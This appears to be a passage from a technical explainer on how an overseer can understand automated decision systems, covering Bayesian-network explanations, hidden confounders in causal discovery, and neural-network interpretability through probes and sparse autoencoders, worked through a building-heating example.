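An auditor could use such queries to test a network before anyone relies on it, including on cases that have not yet happened. Like the proofs about the heating controller, the answers describe only the model. A network with the wrong false-alarm rate for X-rays would pass any check that its author based on the same mistaken belief.

An explanation of the reasoning, which tells the user how the observations led to the result, is the hardest kind to produce. Yuan and colleagues say this is because a Bayesian network follows the rules of probability and doesn't try to imitate human reasoning. MYCIN could display its rules because doctors had supplied them as steps that a doctor might take, but few doctors multiply messages between nodes, which is how a Bayesian network can compute its result.

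Even when all the arithmetic is visible, there may be no single right way to divide the credit between observations. The absence of tuberculosis does not by itself change the probability of cancer, because the two diseases are independent. If the doctor enters that result first, the X-ray accounts for the whole rise from 5.5 to 53.3 per cent, but if she enters the X-ray first, the tuberculosis result accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the rise. An older program, BANTER, assessed each observation alone, which Kyrimi and colleagues warn can mislead because it ignores the other evidence. Their own method removes one observation at a time from the full set and measures how much the result changes. In ASIA, BANTER's approach would make the tuberculosis test look irrelevant, while theirs would show its contribution.

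Kyrimi and colleagues designed three-stage explanations for doctors treating injured patients. The doctor first sees which observations support the prediction and which conflict with it. She can then see the unobserved variables through which the evidence acted, and finally how each observation affected those variables. In their illustration, a patient is 8.7 times as likely as the average trauma patient to develop a clotting disorder. Bleeding in the chest and a high-energy injury support this prediction, while a clear abdominal scan conflicts with it. The second stage shows that the evidence acted through two unobserved variables, tissue injury and the blood supply to the tissues.

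Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about uncertain situations. In one, Harry starts sneezing at a new acquaintance's house, either because he is getting a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints, which point to a cat and make the cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog barking next door, which could have left the prints, so the cold becomes more likely again. Most participants correctly judged whether each clue made the cold more or less likely, but they hardly used numbers. Some followed the effect from one event to the next, but more compared a few complete stories, such as "a cold, no cat, and the dog made the prints".

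The two researchers based a method of explanation on each of these strategies and built a prototype program that explained a result by comparing the most probable stories. Comparing stories is a good approximation if the person considers the most likely ones, but it can lead to severe errors if she overlooks one of them. People find stories easier to follow than messages, but an explanation made of a few stories leaves out the many unlikely ones that also went into the result.

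### Turning messages into sentences

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) generate explanations that follow the path of the messages. A factor argument is a part of the graph through which evidence flows from one or more observations to the variable the user asked about. For the patient with the abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, the program writes that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, and that this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer much more likely.

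The program uses "strongly" for arguments with a strength between 1 and 10. It measures strength by the logarithm of the odds the argument would produce if both answers had started out equally likely. In his earlier paper, Sevilla gives this argument a strength of 2.98. This is the natural logarithm of 0.98 divided by 0.05, the two numbers in the message to lung cancer, so the sentence agrees exactly with the calculation. But a strong argument can still leave a disease only slightly more likely than not, as it does here. A hurried reader may take "strongly more likely" to mean "very likely". Henrion and Druzdzel had already pointed out that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean different things by "uncommon".

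The program also decides which observations belong in the same argument. It calculates the effect of two arguments separately and together. If the joint effect is close to the product of the separate effects, it presents them separately. Otherwise it combines them. It must combine the X-ray and the tuberculosis test, for example, because the test is evidence about cancer only when the X-ray result is known.

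Sevilla and colleagues call their formula for the effect of each step purely heuristic, so they tested it against message passing. For each of seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, they made 200 random choices of observations and target, then combined the arguments into an estimate of the target's probability. The mean error ranged from 0.07 to 0.14, which is large because an error of 0.14 could turn 53 per cent into 39 or 67. The rank correlation was 0.92 or more, so the method put cases in nearly the right order, but it tended to exaggerate the strength of the arguments. An overseer can reasonably use these explanations to find the paths that mattered, but should take the probability from the network.

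They also asked 25 people from their professional network to compare explanations of ASIA, and dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Only two of the 25 were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand the change in probability. Factor arguments averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for a plain statement of the probabilities before and after and 3.15 for Kyrimi and colleagues' method. When participants chose the most helpful method, factor arguments received 27 of 41 votes.

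The preference is clear, but the participants were rating their own understanding. Nobody tested whether they could predict what the network would do with another patient or notice an error in a table, and an overseer would need to do both. The participants were mostly computer scientists and engineers looking at eight variables, and some complained that the factor arguments were too detailed.

### Exact reasons for a classification

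Many Bayesian networks are used to classify cases, and an overseer can get explanations of these classifications with a guarantee. Suppose the clinic always has the X-ray and the tuberculosis result, and refers a patient to a cancer specialist whenever the probability of lung cancer exceeds 50 per cent. Only one of the four possible combinations of results leads to a referral, so the whole classifier reduces to a single logical formula: "the X-ray is abnormal and tuberculosis is absent". The tuberculosis result added only 4.4 percentage points to the patient's probability of lung cancer, but she would not be referred without it.

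*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents an algorithm that derives such formulas for much larger networks. The algorithm produces a logical circuit, a structure of "and", "or" and "not" operations that gives the same classification as the network for every possible input. A program can extract sufficient reasons from the circuit, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. It can also extract necessary reasons, which identify minimal changes that would undo the decision.

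In one example, a patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the network assigns her to disease type 2. The high blood pressure and positive scan were enough for that result, whatever her heart rate. If her blood pressure had been normal, or if the scan had been negative and her heart rate low, the network would have chosen another type. These explanations are exact, whereas methods that treat a classifier as a black box and only try out inputs give approximate ones.

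Zhang and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 554 problems drawn from five networks of 54 to 223 variables. It completed 492 within the four-hour limit for each problem, while the best earlier algorithm completed 166. The circuit does not record the degree of belief. A patient with a probability of 53 per cent and one with a probability of 99 per cent satisfy the same formula, so an overseer who wants to know which referrals were close calls still has to query the network.

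### Limits of size and of names

The amount of computation an exact answer takes depends more on how densely the variables are connected than on how many there are. Exact methods collect variables into overlapping groups and handle each group in a single table. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the grouping keeps that group as small as possible. Each extra yes-or-no variable in a group doubles the table. Among Zhang and Darwiche's networks, one with 168 variables had an estimated width of 7, so its largest table would have 256 entries if every variable had two values. Another with 223 variables had a width of 18, for which the table would have 524,288. A computer can process a table that large, but nobody can follow a decision through it by reading. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their explanations for networks of about 20 variables and a treewidth of 2.

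The computation needed also depends on the type of question. Nicoletti and colleagues tried BayesL on a medical network of 1,041 variables. Their program found single probabilities in under a second, but it took 152 seconds to find the most probable combination of values for two variables, and it ran out of memory when asked for the most probable values of all the unobserved variables.

Approximate methods can be faster but add errors of their own. Rejection sampling, for example, simulates many cases and discards those that contradict the observations. Out of 10,000 simulated patients in ASIA, only about five would have visited Asia and contracted tuberculosis. Any estimate for such patients would rest on those five, so a second run could give a noticeably different answer. An overseer reviewing a rare case therefore needs to know which method produced the probability and how many samples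 it used.

An overseer also needs names to understand the variables. Developers can let a learning algorithm add unobserved variables because they help the network fit the data. Such a variable has a table like any other, and the program can pass messages through it, but an overseer may be unable to find out what it stands for. An arrow between named variables, such as from smoking to cancer, doesn't necessarily show that one causes the other, though the names can suggest it. The same joint distribution can often be written with the arrow reversed, and an arrow may reflect a common cause that the graph leaves out.

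### Adding an objective

ASIA gives a 53 per cent probability of lung cancer but doesn't specify what the doctor should do. A biopsy might be sensible at 53 per cent or at 5 per cent, depending on how dangerous the biopsy is and how much harm a missed cancer would do. Likewise, the manager can find out from the heating network why the probability was 35 per cent, but not why the heat pump starts at 30 per cent.

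An influence diagram supplies what is missing. It extends a Bayesian network with decision nodes, which list the available actions, and a utility node, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good or bad it is. The program then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | observations, action) × utility(outcome, action)

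The program has to choose whether to start the building's heat pump at four. Suppose that an early start costs 6 dollars in electricity and always warms the room in time, and that the designers valued a cold room at nine o'clock at −20 dollars. Starting has an expected utility of −6. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.35 × (−20) = −7, so the program starts the heat pump. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of a cold room is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30, which gives the 30 per cent threshold.

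The manager can now explain the purpose of the early start as well as its causes. It avoided an expected loss of 7 dollars at a cost of 6 dollars. If the price of electricity doubled, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent and the heat pump would stay off that night, whereas a fixed 30 per cent rule would still start it. She can also calculate which change in the numbers would have reversed the decision. Henrion and Druzdzel mention a 1986 program that explained in words why one decision had a higher expected utility than another. They also suggest choosing the scenarios in an explanation by their expected utility, because an unlikely scenario in which a patient dies may deserve more attention than a likely one with minor consequences.

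The utilities show how much of one thing the designers were willing to give up for another, whereas a feedback controller's setpoint gives only a target. The program uses these numbers directly each time it compares actions, so an overseer who reads them is reading the objective that produced the decision. She still has to judge whether they are the right ones. If the utility node covers only electricity and cold tenants, the program will let an unoccupied room freeze to save money, because the node doesn't account for burst pipes.

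## Why can a hidden confounder escape a model whose every part is readable?

The manager's heating network has a variable for the window, so she could see how much a possibly open window contributed to the 4 a.m. start. Suppose she had built a network from older records instead. For years, a caretaker set the heating in room 12 to high or low each evening and noted whether the room was too cold the next morning. On half the nights, a tenant had left the window open. The caretaker usually noticed the draught and set the heating to high, but he never recorded whether the window was open.

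A hidden confounder is an unrecorded common cause of two or more recorded variables. The window is one because it affected both the heating setting and the morning temperature. A network built from the caretaker's records can be completely readable and match those records exactly, yet still lead the manager to choose the wrong setting.

### Observing a setting and choosing it

The caretaker chose high heating on 80 per cent of the nights when the window was open and on 20 per cent of the nights when it was shut. Over 1,000 typical nights, that gives:

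| Window | Heating | Nights | Nights when the room was too cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Open | Low | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Shut | High | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Shut | Low | 400 | 120 (30%) |

High heating cuts the risk of a cold room by 20 percentage points, whether the window is open or shut. But the records don't include the first column. They show 210 cold mornings after 500 nights of high heating (42 per cent) and 190 after 500 nights of low heating (38 per cent). From these figures, the manager would think that high heating makes the room slightly colder.

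The figure of 42 per cent is P(cold | high), the probability of a cold room given that someone observes high heating. To choose a setting, the manager needs P(cold | do(high)), the probability of a cold room if she sets the heating to high every night, whatever the window is doing. The two calculations for high heating are:

P(cold | high) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

P(cold | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

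For low heating they are:

P(cold | low) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

P(cold | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Both calculations use the same risks of 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weights differ. When the caretaker chose the setting, high heating meant the window was probably open, so the open window gets a weight of 0.8. If the manager sets the heating without looking at the window, her choice gives no information about it, so the open window gets its usual weight of 0.5. Ni (2026) makes the same point more generally in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explaining that conditioning on an observed value keeps the information about what caused it, while an intervention replaces those causes.

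### A perfect fit with the wrong advice

Suppose the manager draws an arrow from "heating" to "too cold" and fills in the tables from the records. The network needs only three numbers: a 50 per cent chance of high heating, a 42 per cent chance of a cold room when heating is high, and a 38 per cent chance when it is low. It reproduces the frequency of every combination in the records, so no test against those records could reveal an error. If she adds utilities, the program will choose low heating, which is cheaper and seems warmer. She would expect a cold room on 38 per cent of mornings but get one on 50 per cent.

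She can't find the mistake by checking the numbers, because they describe the records correctly. The mistake is to read the arrow as the effect of changing the heating. Other graphs fit the records equally well but make different predictions about what would happen if she set the heating herself:

| Graph | Too cold if she sets high | Too cold if she sets low |
|---|---|---|
| Heating affects cold, no hidden cause | 42% | 38% |
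| Cold affects heating, no hidden cause | 40% | 40% |
| A hidden cause affects both, and heating has no effect | 40% | 40% |
| The window affects both, and heating affects cold | 30% | 50% |

The manager can reject the second graph because a cold morning can't affect what the caretaker did the evening before. She knows this from the order of events and couldn't have learned it from the percentages alone. Nothing in the records lets her choose among the other three graphs. Records from ten times as many nights would give her more precise estimates of the 42 and 38 per cent, but all three graphs would still fit.

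The same problem arises beyond this example. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged questions in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom, interventions above it, and what would have happened otherwise at the top. According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can answer an interventional question from observational information alone. For example, a shop's past sales alone don't show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers would change their behaviour. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the answers to such questions. An analyst therefore has to add assumptions about the causes, and the strength of her conclusion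 depends on them.

### What patterns of independence can show

With more than two recorded variables, the data can rule out some graphs through conditional independences, which an overseer can read off a graph's arrows by d-separation. Two graphs without hidden causes are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet.

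Suppose the records cover heating, room temperature and tenants' complaints, and heating and complaints are independent once the temperature is known. Heating may affect temperature, which affects complaints, or temperature may affect both, because the thermostat and the tenants respond to it. These graphs are Markov equivalent, but turning up the heating would change the number of complaints only in the first graph. Ni works through the same pattern with linear equations and normally distributed noise. The effect of the first variable on the last is the product of two coefficients in one graph and zero in the other, though both generate the same data.

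The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) searches for graphs that fit the data while allowing for hidden common causes. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) divides it into three steps. FCI begins with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line wherever a statistical test finds the pair independent, either outright or given some of the other variables. It then looks for colliders, which are variables where two arrowheads meet, and marks those arrowheads. Finally, it applies logical rules to work out as many of the remaining marks as it can.

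The result is a partial ancestral graph, which summarizes all the graphs that the tests can't distinguish. Each end of a line in it is an arrowhead, a plain tail or a circle. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains that an arrowhead or tail appears where all those graphs have the same mark, and a circle where some have an arrowhead and others a tail. A line with arrowheads at both ends stands for a hidden common cause.

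FCI can't say much about the caretaker's two variables. If it detects that they are related, it joins them by a line with a circle at each end, which leaves every graph in the table above open. It can do better with more variables. Suppose the records also include the price of electricity, the noise level in room 12 and whether there were roadworks outside. The price affects the caretaker's choice of heating, and roadworks affect the noise. An open window lets in noise and leads the caretaker to turn up the heating. In the records:

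1. Heating and noise are related, because the window affects both.
2. Price and noise are independent. If heating affected noise, the price would affect it too, so FCI puts an arrowhead at heating on the line between heating and noise.
3. Roadworks and heating are independent. If noise affected heating, so would roadworks, so FCI puts an arrowhead at noise.

The line now has two arrowheads, which means neither variable causes the other and something unrecorded affects both. FCI has detected the window's influence, but the graph doesn't identify the window or show whether there is one hidden cause or several.

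FCI assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. In room 12, two effects nearly cancel. High heating lowers the risk of a cold room by 20 percentage points, but the window's influence makes high-heating nights look 24 points worse, which leaves a difference of 4. If the caretaker had chosen high heating on 75 per cent of open-window nights and 25 per cent of the others, the difference would have been zero, and FCI would have removed the line between heating and cold. Even the real difference, 42 against 38 per cent, is too small for a standard test to detect reliably in 1,000 nights.

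An arrow in the output doesn't rule out confounding either. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) points out that a directed edge in the kind of graph FCI works with can "hide" a confounder. If heating affects cold and the window affects both, the graph shows only an arrow from heating to cold. An overseer therefore can't conclude from the missing double arrowhead that nothing else is involved.

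### Detecting, identifying and estimating

An analyst who detects confounding knows that some unrecorded cause exists. To identify the confounder, she has to find out what it is or at least reconstruct how it varied. Estimating an effect despite confounding is a third task, which may not require identifying the confounder. For example, the manager could find out by experiment how well high heating works without ever learning about the window.

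*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) presents a method that can only detect a possible hidden confounder. The method learns a causal graph from measurements over time, then repeats the analysis with more and more of the past included. If the recorded variables contain all the relevant history, the graph should stop changing. In simulations with an unrecorded common driver, the graph kept changing in all ten runs with one learning algorithm and in eight of ten with another. It was stable in every run without such a driver. But measurement errors, overlooked delays or changing conditions can also make the graph change, so an unstable graph is a reason to investigate but doesn't show the cause.

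Methods for detecting hidden confounders are unreliable. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a neural network of the same name, trained on simulated data to find causal arrows and pairs of variables with a hidden common cause. The paper compares it with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained network. To create confounders they could check, the researchers took datasets for which they had a causal graph, deleted 15 per cent of the variables and tested whether each method could flag the pairs that now shared a hidden cause.

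They scored the flags by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that are really confounded, with recall, the share of confounded pairs that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a method flags 10 pairs, and 4 of them are among the 20 confounded pairs, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.27. A perfect method would score 1 on all three.

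In five networks, Blöbaum and colleagues hid "hub" variables, which have at least two direct effects. In 14 datasets, they hid variables at random:

| Average F1 | FCI | FoundCause | CDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs hidden, all pairs | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.126 |
| Hubs hidden, no pair in which one variable affects the other | 0.228 | 0.158 | 0.128 |
| Random variables hidden, all pairs | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.052 |
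| Random variables hidden, no pair in which one variable affects the other | 0.075 | 0.158 | 0.077 |

The scores for all pairs are somewhat unfair to FCI. When one variable affects the other, directly or through other variables, a correct FCI output joins the pair by a single arrow, as with heating and cold, and the test counts the hidden cause as missed. The scores are similarly unfair to CDFM because its developers trained it to give priority to a direct arrow. The scores are still low when such pairs are left out.

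Based on the published counts of confounded pairs, a program that flagged every pair would have an average F1 of about 0.31 with hubs hidden and 0.10 with random variables hidden, which is more than any of the three methods scored on all pairs. Such a program would be useless, so F1 alone is a poor guide here. With hubs hidden, about 48 per cent of FCI's flags were correct, while about 19 per cent of the pairs in an average network were confounded. FCI's flags were therefore informative in that test, but it missed about 86 per cent of the confounded pairs.

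One of the 14 datasets was ASIA, the imaginary chest clinic. Hiding one variable at a time produced only two confounded pairs, and FCI found neither. Hiding smoking confounded lung cancer and bronchitis, and hiding "tuberculosis or cancer" confounded the X-ray and shortness of breath.

Blöbaum and colleagues also ran FoundCause and FCI on the 14 complete datasets, in which every common cause was recorded. FoundCause flagged 19.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 19.2 per cent when variables were hidden, and FCI flagged 5.0 per cent, compared with 5.4. On average, the flags didn't distinguish a hidden common cause from a recorded one. An overseer could use a flag as a reason to ask what else might affect both variables, but the lack of a flag should not reassure her.

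### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the manager tosses a coin each evening to choose between high and low heating. Apart from chance differences, the window would then be open equally often under both settings, and any confounder she hadn't thought of would be balanced too. A hundred nights with each setting would usually be enough to show that high heating helps, which no number of nights could show if the caretaker chose the setting. She has to assume that the caretaker follows the coin and that tenants will treat the window later as they did during the trial. In many other situations, an experiment would be too dangerous, expensive or unfair.

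She could also use the trial to check the old records. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a test for hidden confounders that compares an average from a randomized trial with the same average from observational data. In room 12 under high heating, the trial would give about 30 per cent, while the records give 42 per cent.

A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one. Suppose room 12 had a window sensor that was right 90 per cent of the time. If the manager treats its readings as the truth and calculates the effect as before, she gets a 36 per cent risk with high heating and 44 per cent with low. The direction is right, but the difference is less than half the real one. If she knows the sensor's error rate, she can correct for it and recover the true 30 and 50 per cent exactly, but only if the errors have nothing to do with the heating or the cold. The correction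 would fail if, for example, the sensor stuck more often in cold rooms.

Negative controls are variables that the confounder affects but the supposed cause can't. The noise level is one, since heating doesn't make the street louder. If room 12 is noisy on 60 per cent of open-window nights and 10 per cent of other nights, noise will be recorded on 50 per cent of high-heating nights and 20 per cent of low-heating ones. The heating can't cause this difference, so it reveals a confounder. But this test would miss a confounder that doesn't affect noise, and the manager can't work out from the difference in noise alone how far off the figures for cold are. Some methods combine proxies and negative controls to estimate the effect itself. Adedayo lists the assumptions these methods need, including exclusion (the extra variable has no forbidden influence of its own) and relevance (it depends on the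 confounder).

The manager can calculate how wrong the records might be without any extra variables. The heating was low on 500 of the 1,000 nights, and nobody knows what high heating would have done on those nights. If it had been high every night, the room would have been too cold on at least 210 nights and at most 710. The same reasoning gives 190 to 690 nights for low heating. High heating might therefore reduce the risk of a cold room by up to 48 percentage points or increase it by up to 52. These bounds need no assumption about the confounder, but they are too wide to show whether high heating helps.

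A sensitivity analysis narrows the bounds by limiting how strong the confounder could be. If the window has the same effect at both heating settings, then:

recorded difference = effect of heating + effect of window × difference in how often it is open

0.04 = −0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60

The manager doesn't know the numbers on the right, but she can try out values. A confounder that raised the risk by 40 points and was present only 10 points more often on high-heating nights would account for the whole recorded difference of 4 points. A confounder that weak is enough to make her distrust the records. If she is sure the true values are no larger than 0.40 and 0.60, the effect of high heating lies between a 20-point reduction and a 28-point increase. This range is only as reliable as those limits, which have to come from someone who knows the building.

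Under some conditions, an analyst can reconstruct the hidden variable from its effects. If four measurements each depend on one hidden quantity plus independent noise, their covariances, which measure how strongly they vary together, obey a rule called a tetrad constraint:

cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4)

For instance, if the hidden quantity has a variance of 1 and influences the four measurements with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, both sides equal 24. Ni uses this constraint to show that covariances can reveal a hidden factor even when the measurements are all related to one another and tests of independence therefore provide little information.

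*On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (Lee and Gu, 2025) proves that a hidden variable with two values, such as a window that is open or shut, must have at least three recorded effects. It also assumes that the recorded variables don't affect one another. The caretaker's records meet neither condition, because they cover only two variables and one affects the other. Records of noise, dust and carbon dioxide might come closer, but someone would still have to compare the results of the analysis with the room to work out what the hidden variable is and which of its values means "open".

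Other methods rely on the shape of the distributions. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that data can determine the causal effects among recorded variables in a linear model, even with certain feedback loops, if the confounders follow a normal distribution and the other random influences don't. Jin, Lang and colleagues argue that a confounder often sums up many small unmeasured factors, which tends to produce a normal distribution. That may be reasonable for a confounder like general health, but not for a single window, which has only two states, open and shut, and so can't follow a normal distribution.

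### The same window in other systems

A neural network trained on the caretaker's records would learn to predict a cold room 42 per cent of the time after high heating and 38 per cent after low. Those predictions are accurate as long as the caretaker chooses the setting. Once a scheduling program uses them to choose low heating, the room is too cold on half the mornings. A larger network wouldn't help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) reports that for almost any true causal model, some neural model matches all the observational data but behaves differently under intervention. An engineer who understood every step inside the network would find that it had learned the records correctly.

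A reinforcement-learning agent can also learn from logged data, without trying any actions itself. If its reward is comfort minus energy cost, low heating looks better, because in the log it goes with fewer cold mornings and smaller bills. The agent would learn to choose low heating even if its designers had written exactly the reward they wanted. If it had instead tried both settings at random in the building, it would have found that 30 per cent of mornings were cold with high heating and 50 per cent with low, because its choices wouldn't have depended on the window.

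The designer of a hand-coded controller can make the same mistake before she writes any code. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives a medical example in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. If nobody records breathing, past heart rate can help to predict blood pressure, even though changing heart rate would not change blood pressure. A designer who relied on that correlation would build a controller that adjusted the wrong thing. In room 12, she might write a rule that keeps the heating low at night and cite the records as her reason. An auditor could trace the rule to its requirement, and the requirement to the 42 and 38 per cent, and find nothing wrong with either step. To discover the mistake, he would have to ask the caretaker why the heating was turned up.

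## Which variables can be found inside a deep neural network?

If the neural network runs the building, the manager can only partly explain the 4 a.m. start. The scheduling program started heating early because the network had predicted that the building would need 90 kilowatt-hours of heat between eight and nine, more than the heat pump can deliver in an hour. The manager can check that step because a programmer wrote the scheduler. To find out why the network predicted 90, she records every number it computed that night. The record is complete and exact, but only the inputs and the 24 predictions have names.

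One of them comes from unit 57 in the second layer. The unit multiplies its three inputs by its weights, adds a fixed offset and replaces a negative result with zero:

max(0, 0.8 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.4) = 1.81

The manager can check this sum as easily as she checked the PID controller's. But she knew that the controller supplied 2.0 of its 2.4 kilowatts because the room was cold, and she doesn't know what the 1.81 measures.

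Researchers also call such units neurons and their results activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

The manager searches a year of records for the hours when unit 57 was most active. She finds cold Monday mornings, public holidays, and sunny afternoons when the roof thermometer read too high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal computations, calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on both.

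A common explanation is superposition. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something in the input or the task, and under superposition a network stores more features than its layer has dimensions, meaning separate numbers. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the heating network needs to keep track of frost, public holidays and open windows. Training could give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

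frost = (1, 0)

holiday = (−0.5, 0.87)

open window = (−0.5, −0.87)

On a frosty working day with the windows shut, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It gets 1 for frost and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing the negatives with zero leaves only frost, which is correct. On a frosty holiday, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still detects both features, but at half strength. If all three occur together, their directions cancel out and the layer can't detect any of them. The arrangement therefore works only when few features are present at once. Frost raises the first neuron's activation, while a holiday or an open window lowers it, so the neuron can't be accurately named after any single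 feature.

Features interfere much less in larger layers. A language model with about eight billion parameters typically has layers with 4,096 dimensions, where two randomly chosen directions are usually within two degrees of a right angle. Such a layer has room for far more than 4,096 nearly orthogonal directions.

Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. Unit 57's odd collection of triggers therefore doesn't prove that the network has too few neurons for its features.

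Most of the research concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to this list:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

In a transformer, attention brings information from other tokens into each token's running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. The architecture treats all positions in this list alike, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with a single number. Inside the feed-forward part, a function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to correspond to a feature.

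### Probes for variables the overseer can name

If the manager knows which variable she is looking for, she can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. She records the activations on 200 nights, notes whether the window in room 12 was open, and trains the probe to tell the open nights from the closed ones. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, so by using one she assumes that the network represents whether the window is open as a direction in the space of activations. She can't use a probe to discover a variable that nobody has labeled.

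Suppose the probe is right 95 per cent of the time. It might have learned to do this by itself, without the network representing the window at all. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which the inputs receive random labels that a probe can get right only by memorising them. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

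A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is little evidence that the activations contain the information. If it scored 55 per cent on the random labels, the 40-point difference would be evidence that they do.

The network may nevertheless make no use of that information. Later layers may never read it, or the probe may have picked up something that tends to go with open windows, such as mild weather. To test for use, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and watch what happens to the output, a method called amnesic probing:

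new activations = h − (h · w ÷ |w|²) × w

If the list of activations is h = (3, 4) and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along w leaves (0, 4). If the heating forecast then gets worse, the network was probably using what the probe found, although the removal may have damaged another feature that shares the direction. If the forecast stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of that information elsewhere.

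Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to suggest hypotheses, which an intervention can then test. An overseer who only wants an alarm can be less strict, since an alarm can work even if she doesn't know what the network does with the information.

### Sparse autoencoders for variables nobody has named

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths, to rebuild the activations as ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises:

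loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how heavily the second term penalises using many or strong features. The method assumes that activations are sums of directions and that only a few are present at a time.

The three-feature layer shows why the penalty helps. The activations (1, 0) could mean frost at strength 1, or frost at 1.5 with a holiday and an open window at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Both descriptions rebuild the activations exactly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, simpler description.

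The penalty also makes the standard autoencoder underestimate how strong its features are. Frost at 0.95 has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, and the total of 0.0975 is lower than the correct answer's total. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Another type, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and ignores anything below it.

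These autoencoders don't produce labels for their features. Usually a language model describes each feature based on the texts on which the feature is most active. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) treats such descriptions as hypotheses to be tested on new examples and by interventions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With 64 features active per token, the reconstructions left 11 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Wu and Che attempted the harder task of finding a single list of 65,536 features for four larger models. They trained two such lists, which left between 31 and 53 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the model. They also tested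 each list on a fifth model that had not been used to train it, fitting only a decoder to the new model. The unexplained share was 59 per cent for Mistral and 73 per cent for Qwen.

A large unexplained share can accompany a small change in behaviour. When Wu and Che replaced the activations of the four models with the reconstructions, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by 2 to 14 per cent. When Qwen was the held-out model, it fell by about 65 per cent. Even if the average loss is small, the variable that decided the case an auditor is examining may be in the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

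The lists of features have other faults. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may be dead, meaning they almost never activate. Features also split as the list grows. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or it may split into several features that only detect the word itself.

Absorption is more likely to mislead an overseer. It happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one that should also apply. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. In the heating network, a "public holiday" feature might likewise stay at zero on Christmas Day because a "Christmas" feature is active. A manager who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the holiday.

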